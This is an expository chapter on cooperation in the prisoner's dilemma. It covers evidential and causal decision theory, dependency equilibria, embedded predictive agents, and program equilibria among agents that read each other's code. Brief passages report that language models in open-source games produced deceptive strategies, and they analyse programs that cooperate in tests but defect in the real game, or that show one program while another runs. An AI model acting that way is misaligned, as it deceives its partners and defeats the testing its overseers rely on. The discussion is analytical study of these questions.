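When Ann compares cooperating with defecting, she normally assumes her choice can't alter Bob's action. Almost every equilibrium discussed so far relies on this assumption. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, rejects Bernheim's claim that "the choices of any two agents are by definition independent events". Players deliberate before anyone has decided, so Ann has no more reason to regard Bob's action as settled than her own. Frahm argues that independence makes sense only if players don't know each other's strategies, because players who do know them choose them in a connected way.

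Frahm cites an argument by Mathias Risse about two players who are transparent to each other. Suppose both are about to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but each would switch to cooperating if the other did, and each knows this about the other. They may then switch together, because mutual defection is an equilibrium only in the sense that neither player gains by switching alone. Frahm concludes that rational players may either cooperate or defect.

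The argument depends on a conditional such as "if Ann were to cooperate, Bob would too", and knowing Bob's strategy isn't enough to make it true. If he is going to cooperate whatever Ann does, she gains by defecting. The conditional is more plausible if Bob reasons exactly as Ann does, or if he can read her decision rule before he acts.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose Ann plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself who has the same information. The copy will do whatever she does, so she will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. But the copy is in another room, and nothing she does now can affect it.

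The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave the second box behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copy's choice corresponds to the prediction. Lewis thought that the chooser should take both boxes and that Ann should defect.

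Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion in 1983. He called players *superrational* if they recognize that the same reasoning will lead all of them to the same answer. Such players compare only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, so they cooperate. Unlike team reasoners, they care only about their own payoffs. Hofstadter tested this on twenty acquaintances, with the payoffs of the running game in dollars. Each made a single choice that applied to their games with all nineteen others, and fourteen defected.

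The disagreement is between two theories of how to calculate an expected payoff. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. Ann's action has no effect on Bob's, so she uses the same probability *p* that he cooperates when evaluating both of her options. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has an expected payoff of 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *p* for any value of *p*.

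*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what Ann should expect if she learns that she has taken it. She therefore uses the probability of Bob's action *given* her own. Let *q* be the probability that he matches her, whichever action she takes. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. She should cooperate if

3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 0.71.

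Bob therefore needn't be an exact copy. If he matches her 80 percent of the time, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, so she cooperates. At 70 percent, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting 2.2, so she defects. An evidential reasoner also defects if she thinks her choice is no evidence about his.

### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore calls the case for cooperation the fallacy of the twins. If Ann and her copy must act alike, the outcomes in which only one of them defects are impossible. Ann is then choosing alone between payoffs of 3 and 1, which is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If they can act differently, all four outcomes are possible, and defecting is better for Ann whatever her copy does. Two rational players may well act alike because each works out the rational action, but it doesn't follow that if one did something else, the other would too.

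An evidentialist can reply that the first part of this objection applies only when *q* is exactly 1. When *q* is 0.8, all four outcomes are possible, and they have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoff table doesn't include the probabilities of the outcomes, so believing that the choices are correlated doesn't change the game.

In reply to the second part, the correlation needn't come from both players being rational. Ann may have records showing that agents built like her choose alike 80 percent of the time, including when they choose badly. Such records would also distinguish her from Gibbard's slow arithmetician, who had no such evidence and would have been guessing the total.

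Causal decision theorists think that an agent who cooperates because her copy will probably do the same is like a smoker who refrains because smoking would be evidence of a harmful gene. In their view, both are managing the news instead of improving their situation. Evidentialists point out that two copies who reason evidentially cooperate and get 3 each, while two causal reasoners defect and get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that either cooperator would have got 5 by defecting while the other cooperated. Payoffs alone can't settle this, because evidentialists are comparing pairs of agents, while causal theorists are comparing the options of a single agent whose partner's choice is fixed.

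### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed the *dependency equilibrium* for players who accept such correlations. It is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions in which no action with positive probability has a lower expected payoff than another of that player's actions. Each player calculates these payoffs from the conditional probabilities, as Ann did above.

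Here is a distribution for the running game.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Ann defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 5/7, so she expects 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, or about 2.14. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/7, so she expects 5 × 2/7 + 1 × 5/7, which is also 15/7. The same holds for Bob, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Each player expects more than twice the payoff from mutual defection.

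The same distribution isn't a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator used it to draw private recommendations and told Ann to cooperate, she would expect Bob to cooperate with probability 5/7 whether or not she obeyed. Her expected payoff from defecting would then be 27/7, or about 3.86.

Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is harder to assess, because Ann then defects with probability 0 and the probability of Bob's defecting given that she does is undefined. Spohn therefore uses a sequence of distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability. Suppose the probability that both players defect is a small number ε, the probability that only Ann defects is ε², the probability that only Bob defects is also ε², and both cooperate otherwise. Given that Ann defects, Bob defects with probability 1/(1 + ε). As ε shrinks, this approaches 1, so defecting is worth about 1 and cooperating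 about 3. Mutual cooperation with probability 1 is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

The answer depends on which small probabilities we choose. If each player defects by mistake independently of the other, Bob almost certainly cooperates when Ann defects, so defecting is worth about 5 to her. Assuming independent mistakes, we can also show that mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium, as every Nash equilibrium is. The only outcome that can't be certain in a dependency equilibrium is one player defecting while the other cooperates, because the cooperator gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting. So cooperation is possible in a dependency equilibrium but not guaranteed, and a player still needs a reason to believe in one pattern of dependence over another.

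### Agents that predict their own actions

Such a reason might come from experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn how closely their own behaviour is related to that of others. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its surroundings and treats its own actions as outside inputs. The paper's *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. They therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations, and update on both. An embedded agent evaluates cooperating by evidential reasoning, inferring what its universe is probably like given that it cooperates.

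In a simplified version of one of their examples, Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Ann initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is her exact copy. A copy would always make the same choice as her, while she expects a stranger to do so half the time, so each round in which their choices match doubles her odds that he is a copy.

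| Matching rounds so far | Probability that Bob is a copy | Probability that he matches Ann | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | Cooperate |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.82 | Cooperate |

If Bob starts with the same beliefs, he makes the same choices, and both cooperate from the fourth round on. Oddly, they cooperate because both defected in the first three rounds. If Bob defected in the fourth, Ann would know that he wasn't a copy and would defect from then on.

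Whether the players come to cooperate depends on their starting beliefs. In the original example, a stranger might use a strategy that always defects against a defector, and a long run of mutual defection fits such a stranger as well as it fits a copy. Let *m* be the prior probability of such a strategy. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Meulemans and colleagues show that the players eventually cooperate only if the initial probability of a copy is above *m*/(1 + *m*), which is 1/6 when *m* is 0.2. Below that threshold, the players defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

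Their general result concerns a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent's strategy must be the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to the others', and what actually happens must not contradict those beliefs. The theorem applies to infinitely repeated games and has three main premises:

- Every agent sees all the actions and knows its own payoffs.
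- Its beliefs give positive probability to every finite history, so that it can always work out what to expect given any action.
- Its beliefs contain a grain of truth about the universe it is actually in, including its own strategy.

For any margin ε, there is then a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents stay in such an equilibrium for the rest of the game, except that their beliefs may differ from actual play by up to ε. If they believe their own strategy is independent of everyone else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

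The second part of the definition requires beliefs to be accurate only about what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates may believe that its partner would defect if it defected, and never find out whether this is true. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all the agents use the same agreed account of how their strategies could be related. Nature or a designer supplies that account, so the agents don't learn it from play. This leaves the dispute about copies unsettled, since it becomes a question about which account to use.

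The agents are also idealized. They plan perfectly over an endless future and get their grain of truth from constructions, such as reflective oracles, that no ordinary program can carry out. When agents see only part of what happens, the theorem guarantees a weaker equilibrium in which their private histories may be correlated. The theorem therefore describes the limits of ideal reasoning and doesn't show that two similar systems built today would cooperate.

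### Programs that read each other

The dispute between causal and evidential reasoners doesn't arise when agents can read each other's decision rules. Suppose Ann and Bob each submit a computer program that receives the text of the other's program and then chooses an action. Submitting a different program can cause Bob's program to act differently, so Ann can take this effect into account even if she is a causal reasoner. Binmore's complaint that the game has changed is correct here, but nobody claims that it is still the same game.

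Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this setting in 2004. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own exactly, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

This program defects if the other program differs from it by even an extra space or a renamed variable. Two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it differently would get a payoff of 1 each, although both meant their programs to cooperate with each other.

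Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more tolerant method in 2014, in which a program searches for a mathematical proof of how the other will behave. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to some length, cooperates if it finds one showing that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

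DupocBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, though the reason is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, but this circular requirement doesn't force both to defect. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If S has a proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can prove this from DupocBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. DupocBot finds that proof and cooperates. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result when the limit is high enough.

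DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 5. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

### Limits of reading code

Similar programs can act in opposite ways. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their proof system, where the outcome had been an open problem. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

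A program can have its opponent's full code and still be unable to prove what the opponent will do. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. If there were such a proof within its search limit, the program would cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So, by the diagonal argument again, the program defects, but no proof within the limit shows that it does. Duclaux and colleagues find that the outcomes of some pairings of programs depend on how long it takes to prove that a search has failed, which is an open question in logic.

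A program can run its opponent's code instead of proving what the opponent will do. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and they never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and each program above it copies that, so both cooperate. Each chain of simulations takes 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

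A large ε makes the chain shorter but gives opponents more room to take advantage. An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. This is below 3 if ε is less than 1/2. Occasional defection is a greater temptation. Suppose the opponent defects with a small probability *d*. It gains 2 whenever it defects. But the simulation also shows a defection with probability *d*, so Oesterheld's program defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*, and each of these defections costs the opponent 3. Occasional defection is therefore profitable if

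2 > 3(1 − ε), which means ε > 1/3.

If ε is at most 1/3, no program that finishes running can do better against Oesterheld's program than by cooperating, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium. Under the same condition, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of the repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, which each simulate two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end unless ε is at least 1/2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) generalizes the method. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, every branch can stop at the same depth, and simulation can support a very wide range of outcomes. Without shared random numbers, the range is narrower but still wider than for Oesterheld's original program.

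### What programs can agree on

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. If a pair of strategies, pure or mixed, gives each player at least the lowest payoff to which the other could hold them, then some program equilibrium produces the same payoffs. The proof generalizes the program that checks for an identical text. Both players submit a program that carries out the agreed strategies if the texts match, and otherwise holds the other player to that lowest payoff. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues used a similar model of conditional commitments to extend the two-player result to every average payoff the players could reach by coordinating their actions.

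In Chicken, if both drivers submit a program that swerves when the two programs' texts match and goes straight when they don't, each driver gets 6. A driver who submits a different program gets at most 2. The best symmetric correlated equilibrium gave each only 5.25, and repeated play could reach 6 only if the drivers were patient enough. With programs, the drivers don't need to be patient, because the programs can punish a deviation in the same round. Two players can therefore use programs to achieve in a single game what would otherwise take a contract.

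The theorem doesn't determine which agreement the players will reach. Suppose Ann's program proposes that both swerve, while Bob's proposes that she swerve and he go straight. The texts don't match, so both programs punish by going straight, and the players crash. As with agents who race to commit, each player may have a reason to settle on a demand that the other can't accept. Programs that look for proofs depend less on exact wording, but they don't resolve whose proposal to accept. A program equilibrium also doesn't stop two players from changing their programs together. When Ann, Bob and Carol divide $90 by majority vote, any two of them can still agree on new programs that leave out the third.

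Duclaux and colleagues studied this choice among equilibria in a library of eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found three groups of equilibria. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they always defect and get 0. The third is a single symmetric equilibrium in which both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each expects 3/2. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

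They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With the main library, every random starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation. For two pairings in that library, they had to assume an answer to the open question about proof lengths, and with the opposite answer the share of populations reaching full cooperation falls to 95.9 percent. With a larger library of ten programs, the share was 97.5 percent. These results are encouraging for cooperation, but they depend on which programs the experimenters chose to include.

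Language models can write their own programs, which removes this restriction. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict what such programs will do, and had models submit programs in pairs and in evolving populations. Even though the code was readable, only some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative. Others simply maximized payoffs or were deceptive.

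### Seeing only part of a program

Most agents can't inspect each other completely. Bob may know only which company built Ann's program, or how it behaved in a few tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria in definite programs are the ordinary Nash equilibria in definite actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

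To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate and Ann replaces hers with one that defects but looks the same to Bob's program. Bob's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and Ann gets 5 instead of 3. Tests don't prevent this if Ann's program can distinguish them from the actual game, because it can cooperate in every test and defect in the game.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation when it concerns the opponent's behaviour. In the experiments, a program cooperates if it assigns at least a certain probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues call this threshold the program's caution. They measure transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. When the information concerned behaviour and caution was 0.8, every equilibrium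 at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When caution was 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

The exact figures apply only to this library of eight programs, but the theorem about undetectable deviations is general. It also applies if Ann can show Bob one program and run another. Agreements between programs are therefore self-enforcing only if something outside the game, such as a trusted operator or secure hardware, guarantees that the program Bob reads is the one that acts. The advantage over ordinary contracts is that this one guarantee covers every agreement the programs can express, and nobody has to judge afterwards whether a player broke a particular promise.

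Reading a program also doesn't reveal everything its owner knows. Suppose an object is worth 0.5 to a seller and 0.7 to a buyer. If the seller's program contains the true value, the buyer's program can read it and offer barely more than 0.5. The seller would do better to submit a program that accepts nothing below 0.65. The buyer can then verify what the program will accept, but not what the object is worth to the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that if each trader's value is known only to that trader, and the theorem's other conditions hold, some trades that would benefit both sides won't happen. This is true of every bargaining procedure, including one in which the traders submit programs. The theorem no longer applies if the values can be read, as they might be for an artificial agent whose preferences are written in its code.
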